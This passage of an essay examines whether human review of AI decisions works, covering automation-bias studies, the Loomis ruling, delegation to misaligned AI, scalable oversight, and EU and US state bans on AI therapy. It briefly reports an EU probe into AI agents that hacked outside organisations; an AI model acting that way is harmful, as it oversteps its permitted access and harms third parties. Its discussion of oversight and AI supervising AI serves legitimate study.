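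De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Staff heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also saw only a score, without an explanation that might have persuaded them to stop checking the records. The researchers could not test these factors separately, and they did not know whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

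The first reason may explain much of the contrast with the courts. The Allegheny fault was in the data, and staff had another source that showed it. A judge who doubts a well-calculated risk score usually has no record to check it against, because the event it predicts hasn't happened yet. Reviewers are more likely to help with errors they can check than with bad predictions.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

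The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

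About a third of the participants had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that considered both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, and participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

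Yet the generic system changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. A system can have this effect even if people often ignore it, because its bias always runs in the same direction. If it changed only 5 choices in 100, a manager might never notice, but a bank that made 10,000 choices would make 500 of them differently.

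The fair system did not remove nationality bias, because participants kept applying their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

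The participants were experienced, but they were judging strangers based on six facts for a few euros. The experiment also ran in 2023 with a simple statistical model, so it is only indirect evidence about how people oversee a language model that can generate arguments for its choice.

### What newer studies confirm and what they change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias, the main finding of the older research, persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, although its strength depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found a related difficulty when people supervise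 AI with help from other AI, which is that judges are hard to assist when they know a system is usually right.

Newer work suggests that some people are more prone to defer to AI than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers, who are often trying to finish quickly and know little about the task. All four that found no automation bias tested experts on work like their own. Where experts doing familiar work did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker.

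This is a good reason not to apply Green and Chen's percentages directly to judges, and it fits the Allegheny results. But review can also fail without automation bias, as the judges and bankers show, because professionals can overrule a system badly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often the American public and West Point cadets followed incorrect AI advice and rejected correct advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. The cadets' figure comes from only 20 instances, and they differ from the public in more than their training. Still, the result suggests that teaching people to distrust bad advice does not automatically make them more willing to accept good advice.

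None of this shows that review works in general, or that it never does. A legislature that allows AI on condition of human review needs evidence of how well the particular reviewers catch that system's mistakes on that task. Without such evidence, it should ask whether it would allow the system without review, because that may be close to what it is approving.

### What helps reviewers

One promising change is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, using predictions about defendants and borrowers. One group made a prediction, saw the risk score and then predicted again. Other groups saw the score immediately, with or without extra help such as an explanation or feedback on each result. Green later cited the experiment as evidence that deciding first can help, but did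 not say by how much.

The scope for improvement is limited when the algorithm is better than the people. Green and Chen express the benefit of each arrangement as:

gain = (people with the score − people alone) / (score alone − people alone)

Each term is an average accuracy score between 0 and 1. A gain of 0 means people did no better than they would have unaided, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the algorithm. In *Disparate Interactions*, people averaged 0.756 alone and 0.786 with the score, while the algorithm averaged 0.807, so simply showing people the score produced a gain of about 0.59. Deciding first could have added at most another 0.41, unless it helped people beat the algorithm.

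Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use an AI system's predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Explanations may be more useful for the narrower purpose of improving fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explaining a system's fairness led to fairer parole decisions.

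The evidence for giving reviewers fewer cases is less direct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and the experiment with 2,784 people showed that effort matters. A reviewer with seven working hours can spend seven minutes on each of 60 cases, but only 42 seconds on each of 600. Reviewers in Allegheny could hardly have consulted the original records in 42 seconds. These studies do not show how many cases are too many, so an agency would have to test its own workload.

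Reviewers also need real power to overrule the AI system. Allegheny hotline staff declined about a third of the investigations that the tool marked as mandatory, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. But judges have more power than hotline staff and have often used it badly, so authority seems to help most when reviewers also have independent information. It may help little if they fear that their employer wants them to agree with the system.

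Article 14 will require a second reviewer for some face matches, and this could help a great deal. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4%. But if both trust the software for the same reason, they will tend to miss the same false matches, and together they could still miss up to 20%. The second reviewer should therefore not know what the first decided.

Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to Green. The EU Policy Lab recommends that organisations also monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions continuously. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the 5,724 choices made by everyone who used the generic system showed a bias against women that one person's 12 choices would not have shown.

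## Can good checking settle where AI belongs?

Reviewers often fail to correct AI systems' mistakes, but better methods may change that. Suppose reviewers caught every wrong output, left every correct one alone and cost nothing. A legislature deciding whether to allow AI in a domain would no longer have what may be its biggest worry, but it would still face any question that doesn't depend on whether individual outputs are correct.

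### What perfect checking would leave open

Some uses of AI are wrong in their purpose. Suppose a government uses software to identify its anonymous critics from their writing style. Perfect checking would ensure that the police never misidentified anyone, which would only make the software better at silencing critics. Green reports a similar objection from critics of predictive policing and face recognition, who describe injustices that would persist "even (or especially)" if the tools became more accurate. A checker who objected to the software's purpose could reject every match, but that would be a ban imposed case by case by someone without the authority to impose it, and the next checker could lift it.

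Other effects appear only across many decisions. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to weigh risk more heavily against other considerations. Suppose the judges in one county jail 3,000 of 10,000 defendants before trial, and 3,400 once they have a score. If a reasonable judge could have ordered each extra detention, someone reviewing the cases one at a time would find no mistakes. Yet the county has become stricter without anyone choosing that. The problem is partly missing data, since good statistics would reveal the change, but the county would still have to decide whether fewer crimes would justify jailing 400 more people.

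People may also have a claim to be judged by a person. Green, citing Huq, accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he also cites Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. Checking by another AI could not meet such a claim, however accurate it was. Checking by a person might, if the official weighs the whole case and treats the AI's output as one document among many. An official who only confirms that the AI applied the rules correctly has judged the AI rather than the applicant. The claim seems much weaker for a parking fine than for a prison sentence, and someone who cares only about getting the right result has no reason to accept it at all.

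Finally, some choices between values have no correct answer to check against. Suppose a family earns $10 a month over the limit for a benefit but has just lost its home. A checker told to enforce the limit would reject the application, and one told to allow for hardship would approve it. Both could be following their instructions perfectly. Green quotes the view that there is "no 'objective' solution" to the balance between rules and discretion, so somebody has to choose the balance before the checking starts.

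### How good checking can protect a bad use

Green argues that better oversight could make a bad use of AI harder to stop. If people reliably corrected a system's errors, critics would find it harder to argue that an agency should not use the system at all, or to hold the agency's leaders responsible for the harm the system did. This is a prediction about politics, and Green's examples show only poor oversight reassuring the public. Excellent oversight ought to satisfy critics who objected only to errors, but it does damage when officials offer it as a reply to people who objected to the system's purpose.

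Courts can give the same kind of reply. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use risk scores in sentencing largely because judges could still disregard the scores.

Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten on three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also carried a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The sentences totaled 11 years, including six in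 confinement.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, for three reasons.

| Loomis's objection | The justices' answer | Would a more accurate score meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept its method secret, so he could not test its accuracy | He could check the 21 answers about his record and dispute the result, and future reports must list doubts about the tool | Largely, if independent tests proved the accuracy |
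| The score described a group of similar offenders, not him | Judges weigh it with other facts and can disregard it | Partly, but it would still be a forecast and not a judgment of what he had done |
| The score took gender into account | Doing so makes it more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on gender | No, because he objected to using gender even if the statistics were right |

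The justices answered the second objection by pointing out that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such a tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool could not detect. They expected judges to use the same discretion.

They also limited how the scores may be used. Judges may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The main reason was that a sentence also has to deter crime and punish past wrongdoing, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't show how much punishment a person deserves. This is a domain decision, and it would stand even if the forecast were perfect. So Green's complaint that the court should have looked harder at whether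 an algorithm may alter a sentence is only partly fair.

These limits are hard to enforce, however. The trial judge, who had cited the scores when ruling out probation, later said that the sentence would have been the same without them, and the justices accepted this. But Green cites evidence that people give more weight to whatever a score emphasises without noticing, so a judge's honest account can still be wrong. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that courts may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, yet an appeal court has no good way to tell which a judge has done.

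### Where reliability settles most of the matter

In many domains, people already agree on the purpose and the values. Nearly everyone wants tumours to be found, for example. A hospital deciding whether to use software for this has most of the information it needs if it knows how often the software and its reviewers are wrong, and how often doctors are wrong without the software. In such domains, reliability is the main evidence for deciding whether to use AI, which is why both Moor and Green demand proof of it.

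There may also be too many uses of AI for a separate public debate on each. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses, including 445 "high-impact" ones. Caputo, a legal scholar, proposes that courts stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead ask whether it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support thousands of decisions. Courts would then formally consider measured reliability when deciding which uses of AI to uphold. But somebody must still set the standards, and Caputo would require a new procedure whenever a model update in effect changed the rule the model applied.

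### When to hand decisions to an imperfect AI

Some mathematics also supports the opposing case. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) worked out when it makes sense to delegate decisions to an AI whose goals differ from one's own. People already delegate to each other on these terms. A client may use a financial adviser whose fees seem too high, because the adviser knows more about investing.

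In the model, a person either chooses among some options or lets an AI choose. The result depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to it. The person is unsure about all three and picks whichever arrangement has the better expected result.

The strictest test is whether the person would let the AI make every possible decision. If the two have the same goals, the condition is complete trust in the AI's estimates, according to an earlier theorem by Dorst and colleagues. This means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person must also come to expect at least *t*.

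Herrmann and colleagues proved a matching result for an AI whose goals may differ. Let *a* and *b* be any two options, let *u* measure how much the person values a result, and let *v* measure how much the AI values it. The person should be willing to delegate everything if and only if, for every such pair:

E[*u*(*a*)] > E[*u*(*b*)] implies E_AI[*v*(*a*)] > E_AI[*v*(*b*)]

E is the average the person expects after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, and E_AI is the average the AI expects. In words, whenever the fully informed person prefers one option to another, the AI must have the same preference.

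The condition is demanding because a single disagreement breaks it. If the AI and the person rank even one pair of options differently, there is a possible decision in which only that pair matters, and the AI will pick the option the person likes less. An AI that agreed with a hospital about everything except the value of an extra month of life would fail the condition.

But no domain contains every possible decision, and an AI that fails the general test can still be worth using for some decisions. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the person thinks the chance is 50%. The AI is a far better forecaster but much too cautious, putting the chance at 60% whenever rain is coming and 40% whenever it isn't. Each buys a ticket only if the price is below their own estimate. The average profits at a few sample prices would be as follows.

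| Price of the ticket | If the person decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 45 cents | 5 cents | 27.5 cents |
| 55 cents | 0 | 22.5 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 |

The person never loses by delegating and sometimes gains, even though the person and the AI still disagree. If the ticket costs 90 cents, a person who heard the AI's answer of "60%" would know that rain was certain and want to buy the ticket, while the AI would turn it down. That disagreement rules out delegating everything, but it does no harm here because the person deciding alone would not have bought the ticket either.

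Delegating can also be worthwhile when the delegate has different goals. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can choose among three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob, who thinks exactly as she does, can choose among those three and two better ones. Alice earns an average of 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. If Bob kept 1 as a fee, his interests would conflict with Alice's, but she would still get 0.9 by delegating to him, more than she earns by choosing herself. Having more options can also count against an AI, since it may get into worse situations than a person would.

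These results assume ideal reasoners with consistent preferences, which neither people nor language models are. Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegating everything would be even harder with systems whose goals nobody can see clearly. That seems right, and the practical lesson is to judge an AI for a particular kind of work, using evidence about that work.

The theorem also suggests that a user could safely delegate everything if perfect checking ensured that the AI always chose what the user would choose after learning the AI's beliefs. But the model has only one user. A hospital might be satisfied by its own standards while delegating decisions about patients who would rank the options differently. The model can't determine whose values count, which is a large part of the dispute over where AI belongs. It also scores options by their consequences, so a person's claim to be judged by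 a human has no weight unless someone lists it as a consequence.

### What people would accept from a better AI

Simon Friis and James Riley put a version of the same question to the American public. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 adults, who each rated some of 940 occupations. They first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that did the job better and at lower cost than people. According to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the abstract, the sample matched the census and yielded 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation.

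Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Much of the public's resistance was therefore about performance, and better AI could overcome it. People still opposed automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley measured a separate attitude they call moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. School psychology was among the jobs that AI was capable of doing but where people found its use morally repugnant. For cashiers, by contrast, public support for automation exceeded what the technology could do.

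The survey partly supports both sides. For most occupations where opinion changed, evidence of reliability might be all that people want. Such evidence does not address their concerns about using AI as a therapist or a priest.

A study of 589 American adults helps explain the difference. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) listed 80 uses of AI and 20 ways of treating it, such as thanking an assistant. Each participant rated 12 of these items from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and ticked which of five qualities each one had. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31.

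The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. The statistical model gives the following effects for uses by organisations, with the other qualities held constant.

| Quality | Change in acceptability if everyone saw it in a use, compared with nobody |
|---|---|
| Unnatural | −2.62 |
| Dishonest | −2.27 |
| Risky | −1.64 |
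| Beneficial | +1.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Reduces accountability | −0.99 |

Good checking should mainly lower the perceived risk, and it might help with accountability if a named person did the checking. It would do little to change people's views of a use they find dishonest or unnatural. The 91.4% probably overstates how well the qualities explain people's views, because the same participants judged both the qualities and whether the use was acceptable, and someone who dislikes a use may attribute every bad quality to it. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted and rejected each use, the figure fell to 46.6%.

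Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people whether developers should build AI for ten purposes, and why. About 84% of answers favoured the health tools, such as a nutrition planner, compared with 59% for systems that would replace workers. Only 38% favoured an AI primary school teacher. People who rejected a use were more likely to appeal to a rule, for example that the work is inherently human, than to weigh costs and benefits. A lower error rate is a good reply to someone who is weighing costs, but it doesn't address an objection based on a rule.

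Surveys like these are a limited guide to decisions about where AI should operate. Friis and Riley's participants reacted to a description of superior AI, not to years of using it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses, but they measured both at the same time, so experience may make people more accepting, or people who are already enthusiastic may use AI more. None of the participants had to hear evidence, answer an opponent or live with the result, as members of a citizens' assembly or a council might. An average also gives a parent who needs childcare no more say than someone without children. A legislature can learn from a survey that the public will resist a use, or would tolerate one that the law forbids, but the survey cannot establish that the public is right.

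### Letting AI supervise AI

Supervision is itself work with a purpose, so letting AI do it, as many scalable oversight methods would, is a decision about where AI operates. AI companies make that decision whenever they have one model review code written by another, usually without consulting anyone outside the company.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares this choice with a legislature's decision to create an expert agency. An agency knows more than the legislators and courts overseeing it, and it may drift from its purpose. Caputo takes five lessons from the way American law handles the problem:

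- Oversight has to balance control against ability. Constant interference wastes an agency's expertise, while too little lets it pursue aims of its own.
- Delegation should have a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. People might likewise keep control of critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI.
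- Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A court that cannot judge the science can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
- Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate, so an AI that helps make rules should have to take comments into account and answer them.
- Relying on someone else's expertise is sometimes the best choice.

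For example, a company might let an AI help with supervision by researching and proposing the capability level at which a new model needs full safety testing. The AI could do this only on the condition that people gave it clear instructions beforehand and an accountable person accepted or rejected its proposal.

The requirement to give reasons may transfer poorly to persuasive language models. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and its written reasoning will eventually offer a better guarantee than human agencies can. That depends on the tools, and Caputo calls the whole analysis preliminary. But the comparison with human agencies shows that a company that simply switches on an AI reviewer leaves out a stated purpose, a list of decisions the reviewer may not make, and a way for outsiders to object.

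*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a post on an alignment forum, also raises a technical worry, which it calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If a system is safe because a safe assistant helped to check it, someone must first have built a safe assistant without that help, and the post expresses doubt that anyone has.

The post also rejects the goal that researchers often use to motivate this work, an "AI CEO" that runs a company in ways no person could fully evaluate. Its author would rather make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge competently, unaided or with conventional tools, and build broad agreement against anything more ambitious. AI assistance could still add a second safety check if developers released a system only when people approved it both with and without AI help.

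This proposal would allow AI to operate only in domains where people can check its work. That would be a strict limit today, given how much code AI already writes for the leading AI companies.

Some replies disagreed. One commenter argued that an AI capable of running a company is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job, so people should agree to stop building such capable systems instead. Another thought researchers should prepare for AI CEOs because less careful organisations may build them anyway. The first objection is persuasive if the fear is that a system will act against its users, since a rule about its job does not reduce its abilities. It is weaker against limits like the one in *Loomis*, where the concern is what people do with a system that works as intended.

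### How far scalable oversight reaches

Scalable oversight research is almost entirely about overseeing individual AI decisions. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives typical examples of what supervisors have to judge: which of two responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Each concerns something an AI has already produced or done, so judging them better would not show whether AI should have been given the task.

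The research can still inform decisions about where AI operates, because it can show how reliably people would catch a system's errors in a given kind of work. Oversight methods might also help the people who make those decisions. Caputo speculates that scalable oversight could one day let courts verify the substance of an agency's reasoning, whereas today they mostly check its procedure. Similarly, a council could have two models debate a vendor's claim that its software predicts child abuse better than staff do, then compare the outcome with the records of past cases. If the models debated whether the council should score families at all, they might expose factual mistakes on both sides, but the council would have no known correct answers against which to check the rest of the debate.

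## What legislatures, regulators and courts have closed or opened to AI

Legislatures, regulators and courts have been deciding where AI may work without waiting for better ways to check it. They have barred it from some domains, allowed it in others under set conditions, and sometimes required only that a person approve its decisions.

### The European Union's nine prohibitions

The European Parliament and the governments of the member states passed the EU's AI Act in 2024. Article 5 sets out the practices it bans, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine. Most of the bans are narrower than their names suggest because the article attaches conditions to them.

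| Practice | What Article 5 bans | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour | Only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by taking advantage of age, disability or social or economic hardship | Same condition |
| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their conduct or character | Only if the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
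| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Face databases | Building them by mass collection of images from the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from faces or bodies | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
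| Live face recognition | Police use in public places | Three purposes, with outside approval |
| Sexual images | Making them of real people without consent, or making child sexual abuse material | Depends on the system's purpose and safeguards |

Whether a use of AI is banned can depend on human review. Article 5 of the EU AI Act allows software to support a person who is assessing someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. The same assessment might be illegal if the software made it from a personality profile alone.

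Despite the prohibition, police may use live face recognition to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Police also need a national law that permits these exceptions, and a member state may decline to pass one. In London, by contrast, the police authorise their own deployments.

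### The ban on sexual images made without consent

EU lawmakers added the ninth prohibition in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. Its obvious targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. It exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, but national law may provide a defence for people with a legitimate reason to handle it.

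A developer breaks the ban by building a system for this purpose, or by releasing one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without major technical changes. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make the forbidden material.

The rule about safeguards addresses the problem that general-purpose models pose for bans defined by purpose. Suppose two companies sell image generators, and neither mentions nudity in its advertising. One reliably blocks requests to undress a person in a photograph, and the other carries them out. Only the second company breaks the law. Developers can therefore keep a general-purpose model on the market if they can control its outputs, so oversight of individual decisions becomes the way to enforce a ban on a whole domain.

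Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever figure is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000.

No penalty under Article 5 appears to be on the public record. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the power to fine followed that August. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, which is not one of the nine prohibited practices. If this was the Act's first enforcement test, nobody had yet paid a fine for a prohibited use, though a national authority could have settled a small case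 quietly. The lack of fines could mean that companies are obeying the bans or that authorities are not looking for violations.

### The Illinois therapy law

In the United States, the clearest bans on AI are in psychotherapy. Illinois acted early, and its law has become a model for others. Moen (2026) dates the law to 1 August 2025 in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by the maker of the app veisund. The law prohibits anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it limits what that professional may delegate to AI.

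| Use of AI | Illinois law |
|---|---|
| A chatbot offers therapy without a licensed professional | Banned |
| A therapist lets AI hold therapeutic conversations, make therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions | Banned |
| AI drafts a treatment plan | Legal if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| AI records or transcribes a session | Legal with the client's written consent |
| AI handles appointments and bills | Legal |
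| Religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy | Outside the law |

The Illinois rule in the second row goes further than requiring human review. A therapist may not let a chatbot talk a client through a panic attack, even if the therapist reads every word and could step in. Legislators reserved the conversation itself for people, which is close to what Weizenbaum wanted, but they let either people or AI do the paperwork.

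The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not give patients a right to sue. No fine appears to be on the public record, but at least one company has changed what it sells because of the law. By September 2025, people in Illinois who tried to download Ash, a therapy chatbot, saw a message from its maker asking them to complain to their legislators. The company argued that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving the chatbots the state was worried about free to cause harm.

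The company had an interest in saying so, but the weakness it identified was real. A product sold as therapy is easy to recognise, but a general-purpose chatbot may have the same conversation with a depressed user, and its developer can reply that it never offered therapy. A court might reject that reply, because the law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. Until a court rules on it, Illinois has clearly closed its market to products sold as AI therapy, but people there may still be able to confide in general-purpose chatbots.

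### The states that followed

Published counts of similar laws differ. Moen finds six states whose laws deal directly with AI in mental health care: Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also lists six, but has Colorado and Maine in place of Rhode Island and Vermont. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts seven, which are all the states on either list except Utah.

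The lists differ partly because their compilers used different criteria. Moen included only laws whose official text was available, so a state missing from that list may still have a law. Ruder counted bans, but Tennessee's law is a ban only in a loose sense.

| State | What the law does | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits their use of AI | Ban |
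| Rhode Island | Follows Illinois almost word for word | Ban |
| Vermont | Bars therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Ban |
| Nevada | Bars AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, and claims that an AI is a therapist or doctor | Ban |
| Colorado, Maine | Ban AI therapy chatbots, by Ruder's count | Ban, by that count |
| Tennessee | Forbids advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Advertising rule |
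| Utah | Allows mental-health chatbots that identify themselves as AI and protect users' data | Conditional entry |

There are therefore four bans that Moen's survey describes in detail, and six if Ruder is right about Colorado and Maine.

Besides restricting products, the Nevada ban bars clinicians from using AI in direct care and schools from using it as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation, higher than in Illinois. But the words "specifically programmed" seem to exclude a general-purpose model not designed for therapy, unless its provider implies that it is a therapist.

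In Tennessee, a company may still sell a chatbot that counsels people if it doesn't present the chatbot as a qualified professional. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and injured people can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Utah imposes more requirements. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human before the first conversation, whenever a user asks, and when a user returns after seven days away. Companies may not sell users' health information or choose advertisements based on what users type. Fines reach $2,500 per violation, but a company that files a safety policy gains a legal defence.

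The largest counts come from including laws on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Moen's headline figure of 18 laws in 16 states includes 12 of these. They require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find similar requirements, along with safeguards for minors and rules against posing as a licensed professional. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect when they wrote in September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. These laws regulate companion chatbots but leave the domain open to AI, so an adult in New York can still use one if its operator follows the rules.

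### Why California's governor vetoed a therapy ban

California nearly joined the states with bans. Senate Bill (SB) 903 would have stopped anyone from offering or advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. Licensed professionals could have used AI, but they would have had to approve its therapeutic decisions, assessments of mental states and screening of patients, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). State licensing boards would have enforced the bill (Medical Board of California, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, accepted AI as a professional's tool but said in a statement from his office that "it cannot be the professional itself".

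Hardly any legislators opposed California's SB 903. LegiScan's *CA SB903* page lists final votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, while Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. Either Assembly count exceeds the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. It would have let software score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the score. According to the summary of his veto message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom thought the restrictions too broad and objected in particular to requiring professionals to directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to protect professional judgment.

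Hospitals had made a similar complaint. In a letter about an earlier draft, published by the California Hospital Association, a coalition warned that the bill would restrict AI screening and scheduling tools that help patients reach the right care. This is a reasonable objection to the rules for clinics. If a clinic screens 1,000 people a week and a professional spends three minutes approving each result, the approvals take 50 hours a week. But the objection doesn't apply to a ban on therapy by companion chatbots, and legislators could try again with a bill that does only that.

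California Governor Gavin Newsom seems more willing to regulate chatbots than to ban them. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on minors' access to companion chatbots because it could have amounted to a ban for most young people, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which lets minors keep using them but requires operators to assess the risks to children, submit to independent audits and limit by default how long a child can chat. Children who suffer actual harm can sue.

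On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, which may achieve part of what that bill intended. AB 1979 prevents health providers from using AI to perform independently any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also requires them to protect clinicians' freedom to use their own judgment when they receive software recommendations. A hospital therefore could not replace its psychologists with a chatbot. SB 903 would also have covered companies that sell chatbots directly to the public, which AB 1979 seems less likely to reach.

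That day, Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who overrule clinical software. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards that the office lacks the expertise to judge. That may be so, but reviewers who fear their employer are less likely to overrule a machine, and the extra protection might have made clinicians more willing to use the final say California has given them.

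### Dismissals and insurance denials

Some laws allow AI in a domain and require only that a person take part in the decisions that hurt people most. One example is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after vetoing a different version in 2025.

Under laws signed by California's governor, an employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system. If the system is the primary basis for the decision, a person must corroborate it using relevant supporting information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. Even with human checking, an employer may not use such a system to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

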